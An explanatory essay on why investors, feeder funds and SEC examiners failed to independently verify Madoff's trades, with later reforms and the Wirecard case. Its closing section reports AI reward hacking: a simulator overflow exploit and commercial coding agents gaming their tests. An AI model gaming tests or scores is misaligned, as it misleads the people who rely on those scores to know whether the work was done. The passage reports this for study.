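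Only three of the five cases were mainly about false returns or valuations. The other two, Solaris and LeadDog, concerned hidden investments and conflicts of interest. The unit's chiefs said that unusual returns had sometimes been a sign that "something else was amiss". Investigators who follow up on an odd record can therefore find a different kind of misconduct from the one they suspected.

The cases are weaker evidence of early detection. The alleged scheme at the Millennium fund ran from January to October 2008, three years before the SEC brought charges. Bruce Karpati, by then the unit's sole chief, did say that the analytics had put Yorkville "front and center on our radar screen". But seven cases are not enough to calculate an error rate, which also requires the number of funds the SEC flagged and then cleared, and the number of frauds it missed.

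SEC officials said in 2011 that they were already applying analytics to other kinds of adviser and to matters other than performance. Mondaq's *Recent Enforcement Actions by SEC's Asset Management Unit* predicted that the new initiatives would soon reach private equity. In September 2020 the SEC announced the first cases from its EPS Initiative, which uses data analysis to look for companies that have manipulated their reported earnings per share.

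## How investors and feeder funds explained the returns

Many of Madoff's investors could see that his returns did not fit his strategy. They usually had an explanation, and several of these were reasonable guesses. Some investors tried to check their explanations, while others took them on trust.

### When one explanation displaces another

When two unrelated causes could each produce the same observation, finding that one is present gives us less reason to believe in the other. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. For example, a wet lawn is evidence of rain, but it is much weaker evidence to someone who has just seen the sprinkler running.

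Suppose that 1% of investment managers are frauds and 5% have a real source of profit that they keep secret. Either cause always produces a very smooth record, and so do 1% of managers with neither. A smooth record then raises the probability that a manager is a fraud from 1% to 14.5%. The investor would then revise that probability based on what they learn about the secret source.

| What the investor learns about the secret source | Probability of fraud |
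|---|---|
| It exists | 1% |
| Nothing | 14.5% |
| It does not exist | 50% |

If the manager merely says he has a secret source, the investor learns almost nothing, because a fraud would say so too, and the probability stays near 14.5%.

Explaining away is sound reasoning when there is evidence for the second cause besides the observation it is supposed to explain. An investor can look for that evidence by working out what else would be true if the explanation were right, and then checking. If the explanation implies nothing else, or if he never checks, he has no independent evidence for it and is only using it as an excuse to keep the investment.

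### Four stories about Madoff

Markopolos heard several explanations for the returns from managers of funds of funds (funds that invest in hedge funds) who had money with Madoff. He recorded them in his early submission to the SEC and labelled them hearsay. Similar explanations appear in two articles from May 2001. Michael Ocrant wrote one for the trade publication MAR/Hedge, now available from Institutional Investor as *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*. Erin Arvedlund wrote the other, *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*, for the financial weekly Barron's.

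The most common explanation was that Madoff could tell which shares were about to rise from the many customer orders his brokerage received. This was plausible at first, because the brokerage was real and large. It also implied a limit on his profits, which Markopolos estimated at only 3 to 12 cents a share.

Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. It might help a trader who buys and sells within minutes, but it is of little use for predicting a share's price next month. Madoff told Ocrant that he took one or two weeks to build up or sell off his positions, which is far too long for the knowledge to stay useful.

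Markopolos also argued that before 1998 Madoff would have seen orders only for NASDAQ shares, which would have given him no advantage in the exchange-listed shares he claimed to buy. He was probably mistaken. The mathematician and hedge fund manager Edward Thorp, in *My Encounters With Madoff's Scheme and Other Swindles*, describes Madoff as already running one of the largest off-exchange trading firms in 1991, and such firms dealt in listed shares.

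A darker version of the story was that Madoff illegally traded ahead of his brokerage's customers, or gave the fund their best trades. This would have harmed those customers, who would regularly have paid more if the fund regularly bought first. Markopolos told the SEC that comparing the time stamps on trades with the customers' records would show whether this was happening. Investors had no access to those records, but believing the story did not give them a good reason to stay invested, because it meant regulators might close the business and freeze their money.

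The third explanation was perfect market timing. One investor told Markopolos that Madoff had moved entirely into cash in July 1998 and December 1999, just before the market fell. The first move fits the reported returns, since in August 1998 the S&P 500 lost 14.58% and the fund gained 0.30%, about what one would expect from Treasury bills. The second fits badly, because the fund gained far more after it than Treasury bills paid.

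The investor said he knew about these moves because his firm and its custodian bank received the trade tickets by fax from Madoff. But Madoff's own brokerage produced the tickets, so they were not independent evidence that the trades had happened. Real sales on that scale would also have left records at exchanges and at the firms that bought the shares.

The fourth story was that Madoff covered his clients' losses in bad months. Two investors told Markopolos that when the market fell sharply, Madoff recorded only winning trades in their accounts and his firm absorbed the losing ones. If the fund had $6 billion in a collar with a put 5% below the index, covering one bad month could cost $300 million. Madoff told Ocrant that his firm never held more than a few hundred million dollars in shares, so losses of that size should have been easy to find in its accounts.

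Some investors believed that Madoff was borrowing their money to trade with, earning much more than he paid them, and treating their 15.5% a year as interest. Markopolos asked why Madoff would pay so much when banks would lend against such a steady investment for far less. If the firm could have borrowed at 7.5%, it was overpaying by $480 million a year on $6 billion. Markopolos suggested that one reason might be to keep out the rating agencies, which would have inspected the firm's books.

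Investors' account statements listed trades that had supposedly earned the returns, so anyone who believed the subsidy story also had to believe that their own statements were false. The investors still told Markopolos the story "with straight faces" and evidently regarded the subsidy as a benefit.

One London fund of funds, which managed money for Arab clients, asked to send in a team from one of the six largest accounting firms. An audit could have shown whether the returns were real. According to Markopolos, Madoff's side refused, saying that only his brother could audit the performance, for reasons of secrecy. The fund still invested more than $200 million because it found the low volatility so attractive.

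### Madoff's answers in May 2001

Ocrant interviewed more than a dozen traders, consultants and other professionals who doubted the consistency of Madoff's returns, then asked Madoff about their doubts. Four or five others understood the strategy and had little trouble accepting the returns, but most of them also thought Madoff must be using shares or options outside the S&P 100.

Madoff pointed out, correctly, that his returns were far below those of the best-known managers. Over the previous five years, Fairfield Sentry ranked 240th of 423 funds by return. But it ranked 10th by Sharpe ratio, which adjusts returns for volatility, and the sceptics were asking about the steadiness of its returns.

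He replied that the returns looked steady only because investors saw just monthly and annual figures. Within a month, he said, "the volatility is all over the place", and the fund could be down by as much as 1%. Even that is remarkably low volatility for a portfolio of shares.

Another answer contained a mistake about options. Ocrant reports that Madoff said market volatility helped the strategy, because the idea was to exercise the calls when the market jumped. But his strategy sold calls, and only the buyer of an option can exercise it.

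He also predicted that the strategy would do worst in a long bear market or a flat one, and that in a market like that of the 1970s it would be lucky to do as well as Treasury bills. Investors could check this prediction, because shares kept falling until October 2002. In an internal email of November 2003, which the SEC (2003) obtained the following year, a professional investor put the average return on a Madoff investment at 12.16% a year over the previous three years. Treasury bills had paid far less, so Madoff had beaten his own forecast by a wide margin in the conditions he had called the worst.

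Both journalists asked Madoff why he let the feeder funds keep the management and performance fees. He said he was perfectly happy with commissions, which meant he was giving up a great deal of money. Arvedlund calculated that typical hedge fund fees on $6 billion, with a 15% return, would come to $240 million a year. At four cents a share and Markopolos's average price of $46, moving $6 billion into shares and out again would bring in about $10.4 million in commissions. Madoff would have had to do that 23 times a year to match the fees. He claimed to need one or two weeks each way, so the trading would have taken 46 to 92 weeks.

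Madoff gave other answers that could not be checked. He told Ocrant that rivals could not match him because they lacked his "physical plant and a large operation", and that he would not discuss how he managed risk. When Arvedlund told him that other people could not reproduce his results, he said that whoever had tried to work out the strategy had not done a good job, because otherwise the numbers "would not be unusual". By that reasoning, any failure to reproduce his results was the fault of the person trying and not evidence against him.

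Arvedlund accepted the false claim that a split-strike conversion, done correctly, makes money whichever way the market goes. But she also reported that Madoff asked investors not to reveal that he managed their money. One very satisfied client told her that even people with all the trade confirmations could not say what he was doing.

### The feeder funds' fees and checks

Feeder funds were better placed than their clients to question Madoff, but they had more to lose from what they might learn. The same SEC emails include an estimate that Fairfield Sentry's sponsor earned $100 million a year "for doing absolutely nothing", which is consistent with a $4 billion fund that makes 12.5% a year and charges 20% of the profit. The sponsor would have lost this income immediately if it had discovered that Madoff was not trading, whereas it lost nothing by accepting his explanations while the fraud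 lasted.

This incentive makes a feeder fund more likely to overlook a fraud. It does not show whether the fund's managers knew about the fraud, chose not to find out, or sincerely believed in Madoff.

The feeder funds told investors that they had checked Madoff. The Madoff Trustee alleges that Tremont, another large feeder, advertised an intensive process for choosing managers but failed to check Madoff properly. In the case against Fairfield Greenwich's partners, an expert for the Trustee claims that the group used its checks as a marketing tool and that documents available to it showed that no trades were taking place.

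Madoff's firm wrote both the confirmations and the statements that Fairfield Greenwich received, so they were not an independent check. Risk software had the same limitation, because it could only calculate the risk of the positions Madoff reported.

Investors also sued Fairfield Greenwich. In August 2010 Judge Victor Marrero narrowed their case but refused to dismiss it, as Claims Journal (2010) reported. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a claim, so he did not rule on whether the group had done wrong. The Fairfield defendants later settled for at least $50.25 million without admitting liability. In 2009 the group had settled with Massachusetts regulators, who accused it of misleading investors about the checks it carried out. It paid a fine and agreed to compensate investors in the state, without admitting or denying the accusations.

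The trustee's own case against the partners was still unresolved in January 2026. Picard (2026) disputed the partners' version of events in *Trustee's Responses to Defendants' Statement of Material Facts*. In an accompanying brief, the trustee argued that they knew of the fraud and that the court could not decide what they had known without a trial.

In some of his cases, the trustee does not have to prove that the defendant was wilfully blind to the fraud. AlixPartners' *Vineet Sehgal* describes an appeals court ruling that revived the trustee's $343 million claim against a large American bank, which had allegedly accepted money from Madoff's investors despite its own suspicions. A lower court had required proof of wilful blindness, but the appeals court required only "inquiry notice", which means that the bank knew of facts suspicious enough to make a reasonable person investigate. The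 ruling left open whether the trustee could prove this.

### JPMorgan's 2014 agreement

JPMorgan Chase admitted that Madoff kept his clients' money in an account at the bank, and that its London staff had separately invested the bank's own money in his feeder funds. In autumn 2008 they reviewed that investment and could not confirm how Madoff was trading or whether the assets existed. The bank withdrew most of its money.

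In October it told the British authorities that Madoff's returns appeared "too good to be true". It did not send a similar report to the American authorities, although the account was in New York.

US prosecutors charged the bank with two violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, for failing to maintain effective controls against money laundering and failing to report suspicious activity. In January 2014 they agreed to defer the prosecution, and the bank forfeited $1.7 billion and accepted responsibility for the conduct described in an agreed statement of facts. It did not admit to knowing that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme but, according to the agreed facts, some of its staff had found his returns suspicious enough to act on when the bank's own money was at risk.

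### Investors who withdrew or stayed out

Thorp carried out the most thorough check, which was also one of the earliest, after an international company hired him in the spring of 1991 to review its hedge fund investments. The company's account with Madoff had gained between 1% and more than 2% every month for over two years. Thorp saw that the stated strategy should have lost money when shares fell. The client's statements listed sales of index futures that turned the losses in those months into gains, and similar trades that reduced the gains in very good months.

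Thorp asked to visit Madoff's firm, but Madoff's brother Peter refused. Thorp then examined about 160 option trades from the client's statements and compared them with the exchange's records. For half of them, no such trade had taken place on the exchange that day. For many of the others, the client's two accounts had supposedly traded more contracts than the whole exchange. A broker looked up the buyers and sellers in some of the remaining trades, but Thorp could not connect any of them to Madoff.

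The client withdrew its money. This account comes from Thorp himself, who published it after Madoff confessed. If it is accurate, he could prove in 1991 that the firm was recording false trades, because he had compared Madoff's documents with records that Madoff did not control.

An investment manager told Arvedlund that he had taken over a pool of money that included a Madoff fund, and had asked why the fund went up or down in a particular month. Madoff could not explain, and the manager withdrew the money. A fund manager who knows his own trades should be able to answer that question, though failing to answer it does not prove fraud.

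Renaissance Technologies, the firm behind the Medallion fund, was at first concerned about risk. Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004* identifies Nat Simons, who managed Renaissance's Meritage fund, as the author of one of the emails the SEC later found. Renaissance had invested with Madoff through another hedge fund. Simons had heard from a former Madoff trader that Madoff took the best trades for the fund, and he could not see why Madoff let others collect such large fees. He warned that losing the whole investment would wipe out 80% of the year's profits.

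Simons proposed leaving the investment unless his colleagues could quickly satisfy themselves about the risk. He did not need to know whether Madoff was a fraud to make that proposal. If an investor can earn 8% a year elsewhere, the advantage of a 12.16% return disappears once the annual chance of losing everything reaches about 4%.

A risk manager then checked the options. In the SEC emails, he reports that the exchange's volume was far too small for Madoff's fund, and that dealers in the private market had seen no significant trading of this kind. He also noticed that the strike price of the calls was always the one closest to the market's closing level, which someone could know only if they wrote up the trades after trading ended.

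One of his findings seemed to support Madoff. On the days he examined when Madoff was supposedly trading, option volume was three or four times its usual level. Real trades could have caused this, but a forger could also have looked back and chosen busy days.

Renaissance nevertheless kept half of its investment. Varma recounts in *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies*, citing the inspector general's report, that this was a compromise between staff who wanted to leave and others who were reassured because Madoff had survived an SEC investigation.

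Other professionals never invested, and several spoke anonymously to Risk magazine for *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence*, published shortly after his arrest. One banker objected that Madoff held the assets, made the trades and kept the accounts. Banks had also asked Madoff to use managed accounts, in which the manager trades an investor's money but does not hold it. He refused, even when as much as $1 billion of new investment was at stake. Another banker said that most institutions kept lists of acceptable auditors and administrators, so Madoff's clients must have overruled their own policies.

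People who speak after an arrest may remember being more certain than they were. But the SEC's inspector general also reported in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that numerous private firms had decided against investing, even though they had no power to demand information. Some did not believe that such a common strategy could earn the returns. Several doubted the options trading because they found no sign of anyone taking the other side of the trades.

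Some of their rules would also have excluded honest managers, since a manager can have a small auditor and a secretive strategy without committing fraud. An investor who rejects every such manager will miss some good funds, but that is a modest loss compared with losing everything.

### The case for trusting Madoff

Investors who stayed with Madoff also had evidence in his favor. He had been chairman of NASDAQ, and he risked losing a famous brokerage if he were caught committing fraud. Clients who asked for their money received it. The SEC had examined his firm more than once without finding the fraud.

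Suppose each of these three facts was twice as likely with an honest manager as with a fraudulent one. If the facts were independent, they would reduce the odds of fraud by a factor of eight, and the 14.5% probability in the earlier example would fall to about 2%. If the second and third added nothing to the first, the odds would only halve, and the probability would be just under 8%.

The facts that reassured investors depended heavily on each other. Madoff's reputation attracted deposits, which funded withdrawals, and satisfied clients added to his reputation. Prompt withdrawals were also weak evidence that the returns were real, because a Ponzi scheme pays promptly until it runs out of money.

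Kotz found that the SEC's examinations reassured hesitant investors, and that Madoff mentioned the examinations to people who were unsure. Investors reasonably assumed that examiners had seen records closed to the public. They could not know that the SEC had never confirmed Madoff's trading with an independent third party.

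## How the SEC examined Madoff without confirming his trades

The SEC could demand Madoff's books and obtain trading records that feeder funds and their auditors had no right to see. It examined his firms at least nine times between 1990 and his arrest. Three of those examinations and two separate investigations dealt with the advisory business, according to Kotz, but none of the five confirmed his trades.

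### What counts as independent verification

Independent verification means checking a claim against records that the person making it did not write and cannot alter. Several organisations hold such records for American shares and options. The National Securities Clearing Corporation settles nearly all share trades between brokers. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) records how many shares of each stock a broker holds overnight, and the Options Clearing Corporation records trades in listed options. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' regulator, now called FINRA, collected trade reports from its members.

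Other checks are weaker. Questioning a suspect may expose contradictions, but a careful liar can avoid them. Reading his books shows only whether they agree with each other. Asking him for an outside organisation's records is easily mistaken for independent verification because the records have the organisation's name on them, but he may have altered or forged them.

Suppose the investor from the earlier example, who puts the probability of fraud at 14.5%, asks the manager for a DTC statement. An honest manager can supply one that matches his books 99% of the time, and a fraudulent manager who is good at forgery can do so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a match lowers the probability of fraud only to 13.4%.

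Now suppose DTC sends the statement directly. A fraud's books match it 1% of the time, and an honest manager's match it only 95% of the time because he may keep some shares abroad. A match lowers the probability of fraud to about 0.2%, and a mismatch raises it to 77%. These percentages are invented, but the first check is always nearly worthless if the suspect can forge the document.

### The six complaints

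Kotz counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. He treated the three versions of Markopolos's submission as one.

| Received | Source | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about the firm Avellino & Bienes | An unregistered firm was offering "100%" safe investments, all of which turned out to be with Madoff | An examination and an investigation |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Markopolos | The returns and the options trading were not believable, and by 2005 a Ponzi scheme was "highly likely" | An investigation, after the third version |
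| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could copy the strategy, and the options volume looked impossible | An examination from Washington |
| April 2004 | Internal emails at Renaissance Technologies | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading | An examination from New York |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million | Madoff was running a sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale" | No examination of its own |
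| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's billions with his own firm's funds and, the second letter added, kept two sets of records | No new examination |

The SEC's New York office turned down the March 2001 version of Markopolos's complaint after one day, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. The agency also knew about the two sceptical articles of May 2001, but its examiners did not assess them until other complaints arrived.

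### The clearing records of 1992

Avellino & Bienes was an accounting firm that borrowed money from its clients and invested it through seven accounts at Madoff's firm. The SEC suspected that Avellino & Bienes was running a Ponzi scheme, so it sent examiners to check whether Madoff really held the shares.

The examiners visited Madoff on 13 November 1992. According to their report (SEC, 1992), they traced every position on the accounts' October statements to Madoff's own stock record, then traced the stock record to a DTC statement for 12 November. The two matched exactly, and the examiners noted no exceptions.

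Every step of the check depended on Madoff. He had supplied both documents and told the examiners that there had been no trades in the accounts since 31 October. They needed that assurance to compare October's statements with November's records. Kotz thought there was "an excellent chance" that the SEC would have uncovered the fraud in 1992 if it had asked DTC for the statement.

The SEC made sure that Avellino & Bienes repaid its customers, which seemed to confirm that the money existed. But Kotz found that the staff did not seem to have considered that Madoff might have taken the money from other clients. The staff did not investigate him further, even though they had learned that he made all the investment decisions.

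### The unsent letter to the brokers' regulator

The hedge fund manager who complained to the SEC in May 2003 had researched Madoff in 1998 and again in 2003. He asked whether the market could support $8 billion to $10 billion of Madoff's trading, why the accounts held only cash at the end of the month, and why there was no independent custodian. SEC staff considered him highly credible, but the Washington examiners waited more than six months to begin their examination.

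The examiners then pursued a different question, whether Madoff was front-running. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), prepared by consultants from FTI Consulting, explains that they concentrated on front-running because it was their group's area of expertise. A separate tip in December 2003 had alleged front-running, but the manager's complaint did not explicitly mention it, and some of the examiners said they had never seen that complaint.

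The examiners drafted a letter to NASD, dated 17 December 2003, asking for Madoff's trading data. They never sent it, and later said the data would have taken too long to review. Yet they needed the data even to investigate front-running, which required comparing the times of Madoff's trades with the times of his customers' orders. FTI concluded that the data would have exposed the Ponzi scheme.

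In 2004 supervisors moved the team to a project on mutual funds, and the examiners never returned to Madoff or wrote a closing report. Senior managers later said that, after finding no front-running, they would probably have gone on to check his performance and who held the assets.

### Barclays' reply

The New York examination grew out of the Renaissance emails, which SEC examiners found during a routine visit in April 2004. They saw in the emails "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all". Their office waited eight months to start the examination, mostly so that it could assign an examiner who was supposed to understand options. It never contacted Renaissance about the emails.

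This team also looked for front-running and for cherry-picking (giving the profitable trades to favoured accounts). One examiner wrote a note asking who was selling Madoff his private options. The team apparently dropped the question when Madoff said he had stopped using options in January 2004. But FTI later found that Fairfield Sentry's trade confirmations showed trades in S&P 100 options in 2005, and the examiners had obtained confirmations for January 2005 from Madoff.

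He also changed his answer about how many advisory clients he had. He first told the examiners he had none, then four, and then "closer to 15".

Madoff also said that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London. In early May 2005 the SEC asked Barclays Bank for all the trading it had done for two feeder funds, Fairfield Sentry and Kingate, or for any account that Madoff controlled. Barclays replied that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account, which had no recent transactions.

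That reply did not prove fraud, because Barclays added that one of its British affiliates had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. The obvious next step was to ask the affiliate, but nobody did. Kotz reports that the assistant director who received the reply saw no need to follow it up, and that the examiners said they had never seen the reply.

In June the examiners wanted to visit the feeder funds to learn about the strategy and compare their performance. Their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money from Madoff.

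The team decided that Madoff was not front-running and closed the examination. One examiner noted that Madoff's timing was "excellent" and suspected that his brokers in Europe were telling him about orders there, but nobody had analysed whether this was true. The supervisor later admitted that the team had never found out how Madoff earned his returns.

### The enforcement investigation

Markopolos's third submission went to the SEC's enforcement staff, who can take sworn testimony and recommend charges. It explicitly alleged a Ponzi scheme. Kotz found that the staff were sceptical of the allegation almost immediately and spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an adviser and whether the feeder funds' disclosures were adequate.

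Staff notes from February and May 2006, released by the SEC (2006), record Madoff describing a strategy that still used options, although he had told the New York examiners the previous year that he had stopped using them. The notes also mention that the staff had one client's monthly returns going back to December 1990. In the notes, someone named Stuart suggests that Madoff might be buying shares in Europe before their prices reflected news released after the American market had closed. Like front-running, this theory could explain his profits only if he was actually trading.

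The SEC staff asked NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date, and NASD reported that he had held none. He might have been holding only cash that day, but a client's statement for the same date would have shown whether he claimed to be. The staff did not follow up on NASD's answer. They also drafted a letter asking for documents from the European firms that had supposedly traded with him, but decided not to send it.

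The SEC staff had their best chance to catch Madoff when he gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company (DTC). A call to DTC would have immediately shown that he was trading far less than his statements claimed, according to passages from Kotz's report in Benefits Canada. The passages describe not checking as perhaps "the most egregious failure" of the investigation. Madoff expected the staff to check and catch him, according to Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

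The main result of the investigation was that Madoff registered as an investment adviser in 2006. This put his advisory business under the SEC's investment adviser examiners, who knew how to verify returns and custody, but they did not examine him before he confessed.

### Reconstructing the trades

In 2009 FTI made the comparison that the examiners had not made, and the SEC Office of Inspector General published it as an appendix to FTI's review. FTI used client statements and trade confirmations that the New York examiners had obtained from Madoff in 2005, and requested the outside records from the clearing corporation, DTC and NASD's successor.

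To check trading volume, they used the statements of two Kingate funds for 10 to 15 March 2005, which covered four trading days and 44 stocks. They chose all six stocks listed on NASDAQ and drew eight at random from the 38 listed on the New York Stock Exchange. They compared the number of shares Madoff said he had traded for Kingate with the number his firm had reported to NASD.

In all 14 stocks on all four days, Kingate's supposed trading was two to 12 times the total that Madoff's brokerage had reported to NASD. It should have been smaller, because the reported total also included the brokerage's real market-making. The clearing corporation's records gave a similar result, which matters because the NASD figures came from the brokerage itself.

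For holdings, the consultants used Fairfield Sentry's trade confirmations, which showed its positions at the end of January 2005. They worked backwards through the month's last trades to find what it should have held on 26 January.

| | According to Madoff's documents | According to outside records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle shares traded for Kingate, 14 March 2005 | 1,643,600 | 136,850 | 12 |
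| Shares in the 14 companies held for Fairfield Sentry, 26 January 2005 | 35,682,300 | 90,200 | 396 |

The outside figures in the table cover Madoff's whole firm, while his own documents covered only the two Kingate funds in one comparison and Fairfield Sentry in the other. Most of the 90,200 shares at DTC probably belonged to the market-making business, so Madoff may have held almost none for clients.

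Madoff told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American market opened. European trades and shares held by a foreign custodian would not appear in American records. But the London exchange was open for only four hours before NASDAQ's reporting system started each morning, and few people traded shares of large American companies in Europe at that time. FTI thought it unlikely that he could have traded hundreds of thousands of shares of each company there every day.

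FTI concluded that the comparison would have raised a serious red flag, and that further inquiry, including questions to European regulators and custodians, would probably have exposed the fraud. The comparison alone would not have proved a Ponzi scheme. Other claims were harder to check. Treasury bills could have been held in American or foreign depositories, so nobody could easily add up Madoff's total, and FTI did not have enough data to verify the options.

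The Kingate statements showed Madoff opening and closing a position in each stock on the same day, although his strategy was supposed to hold shares for days or weeks. Careful examiners could have noticed this discrepancy from his own paperwork, but they would still have needed outside records to learn whether the trades were real.

### Why nobody finished the check

Inexperience is the most common explanation. Neither examination team had much experience verifying investment returns, and FTI found that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's trades were supposed to settle. In *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an email forwarded to the inspector general, Markopolos (2009) wrote that the New York branch chief lacked the mathematical background to understand his complaint.

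But asking DTC how many shares a firm holds requires no knowledge of options. The staff also thought of several outside checks themselves, drafting the letters to NASD and the European firms and questioning Barclays. Inexperience better explains why they did not recognise the importance of the replies they received.

The narrow scope of the examinations was a bigger problem. Front-running, cherry-picking and better information from Europe are all ways to make money on real trades, and an examiner who rules out one naturally looks for another. Both examination teams finished without explaining the returns, and neither took that as a reason to ask whether the returns were real.

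Poor communication between the SEC's Washington and New York offices wasted much of their work. They examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until he told the New York team in May 2005. The Washington office then sent its papers to New York without a summary of its findings or open questions. Better coordination would have helped, but either office could have exposed the fraud on its own by checking his trades.

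Deference to Madoff probably also played a part. Kotz testified that junior and mid-level investigators were "too trusting" and that many people did not believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme (The Washington Times, 2009). The inspector general found that Madoff tried to "intimidate and impress examiners" and dropped the names of senior SEC officials (Lincoln Daily News, 2009). In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby complained that the staff had deferred more to Madoff than to the people who reported him.

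Madoff's reputation cannot fully explain the SEC's failures. The 1992 inquiry into Avellino & Bienes failed in much the same way as the later ones, yet one staff attorney on the case told the SEC Office of Inspector General that he had not heard of Madoff before it and had no sense of his reputation, though he was only one member of the staff. Inspector General Kotz found no evidence of corruption and no evidence that an SEC official's romantic relationship with Madoff's niece had influenced the examinations.

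A respected hedge fund manager and the staff of Renaissance raised many of the same points as Markopolos. SEC staff found both sources credible, but the examiners still did not check the trades. This makes the flaws in Markopolos's complaints a less convincing explanation, though they might deserve some of the blame. His complaints contained difficult calculations and some hearsay, and he allowed that the returns might be real and come from front-running. A reader without a background in options could have struggled to tell which of the roughly 30 red flags mattered most.

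### The hindsight objection

The important warnings are easy to pick out once the fraud is known, and FTI knew about it before designing its comparison. By 2009 the SEC was receiving hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, most of which did not concern a giant Ponzi scheme. Its examination office told the inspector general that it had too few examiners to inspect every firm it supervised, and that urgent projects had delayed the Madoff work.

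This objection is a weaker defence of the SEC's examinations than of an official who only read one of the 2001 articles. By 2005 the agency had assigned two teams to Madoff, and they had spent months reading his documents and interviewing him. A request to DTC would have added little work, and it would have done an honest manager almost no harm because his clients need not have known about it.

In 2004, SEC examiners already recognised in the Renaissance emails a suspicion that Madoff was not trading, and Markopolos stated it outright in 2005. The draft letter to NASD shows that the Washington team knew where to find the data before it began its examination.

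The claim that reviewing the data would have taken too long is also doubtful. FTI checked only 14 stocks over four days of trading and found large discrepancies in every stock on every day. An examiner would probably have reached the same result with a smaller or different sample.

Hindsight makes some of the missed opportunities look more certain than they were. Barclays' reply had an innocent explanation, and an answer about options on one date could have had one too. But with the DTC account number, the staff would have needed only to compare DTC's holdings with a client's statement, and no plausible delay or clerical error could explain a nearly 400-fold difference.

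### How each failure made the next one easier

Investors who were reassured by the SEC's examinations were relying on very weak evidence. The examiners depended on what Madoff told them and the documents he gave them, so they would have cleared a competent fraud about as often as an honest manager.

The SEC's own staff made a similar mistake. In November 2005, as the enforcement staff took up Markopolos's complaint, an examination official told them by email that it raised "basically some of the same issues we investigated". The email appears in testimony released by the SEC. But the New York team had ruled out only front-running and had not explained the source of the returns. Anyone reassured by the email would have wrongly assumed that the team had settled that question.

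A review published by the SEC found that the enforcement staff did not adequately evaluate information that arrived later, while the Madoff investigation was inactive and waiting to be closed.

### The reforms

FTI made 37 recommendations for the examination office, and the office agreed to all of them. The most relevant one would require examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with an outside organisation whenever there were specific allegations of fraud. Others would give examiners direct access to clearing and trading databases and encourage them to contact a firm's clients. The inspector general's office worried that a few of the examination office's replies were vague or depended on extra money.

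FTI also wanted staff to assess tips within 30 days, begin any resulting examination within 60 days of receiving the tip, and report delays to senior officials. In August 2009 the SEC announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and sort tips for the whole agency. The SEC also began training more than 300 examination staff as certified fraud examiners and, according to Insurance Journal, was using subpoenas more often.

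In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule, which covers advisers who control their clients' assets. Many of these advisers must now have an independent accountant verify the assets in a surprise visit once a year. If the adviser or an affiliate holds the assets, as Madoff claimed to, the accountant must be registered with the national board that oversees auditors and subject to its regular inspections. These requirements address the central weakness in Madoff's arrangements, although the adviser still chooses and pays the accountant.

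When Markopolos first wrote to the SEC, its reward programme covered only insider trading. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a new programme for whistleblowers. Someone whose original information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By 2024 the SEC had paid more than $2 billion under the new programme.

The payments show that tips now contribute to many successful cases, but not how many of those cases the SEC would have brought anyway or whether it catches Ponzi schemes sooner. The custody rule's effect is even harder to measure, because the rule may deter frauds that nobody will ever count. A useful measure would be how often and how quickly examiners obtain outside records after receiving a fraud allegation.

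### Wirecard and false confirmations

Outside confirmation can fail too. Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020, days after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. It had said the money was in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, received documents that seemed to confirm the balances, but both banks said the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client.

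The documents appeared to come from outside Wirecard, which makes this a harder case than Madoff's 1992 DTC statement. They still were not independent verification by the definition used here, because they were not the banks' real records. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY had relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to confirm earlier balances supposedly held in Singapore, without asking the bank directly.

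An auditor therefore has to check how a confirmation reached him as well as whose name is on it. He can look up the bank's contact details himself and write to its head office, so that the client cannot direct him to an accomplice, though someone inside the bank could still be dishonest.

Share trades are harder to fake in this way, because several organisations record each one. If a corrupt clerk at DTC had invented 35 million shares for Fairfield Sentry, the clearing corporation would have had no matching trades, and no other broker would have had a record of selling the shares to Madoff.

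## AI work whose results looked too good

When people delegate work to an AI system, they describe a task, leave the system to work for minutes or hours, and get back a finished result. In programming, an automatic test usually scores the result. The person who set the task may never read the work, so a good score can be the only evidence that the system did what they asked.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving what the task's designer wanted. It predates today's AI models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts a case from 1998, in which a program was evolving ways to land a simulated aircraft. The program produced a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

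Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that they must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning shortcuts. The problem also appears in products on sale. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and editing files.)

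A surprisingly good result may come from cheating, a faulty measure that gives high scores to poor work, an answer the model memorised from its training data, or real ability. These explanations can overlap, and the score alone is rarely enough to tell them apart.

### Speed-ups and the limits of the hardware

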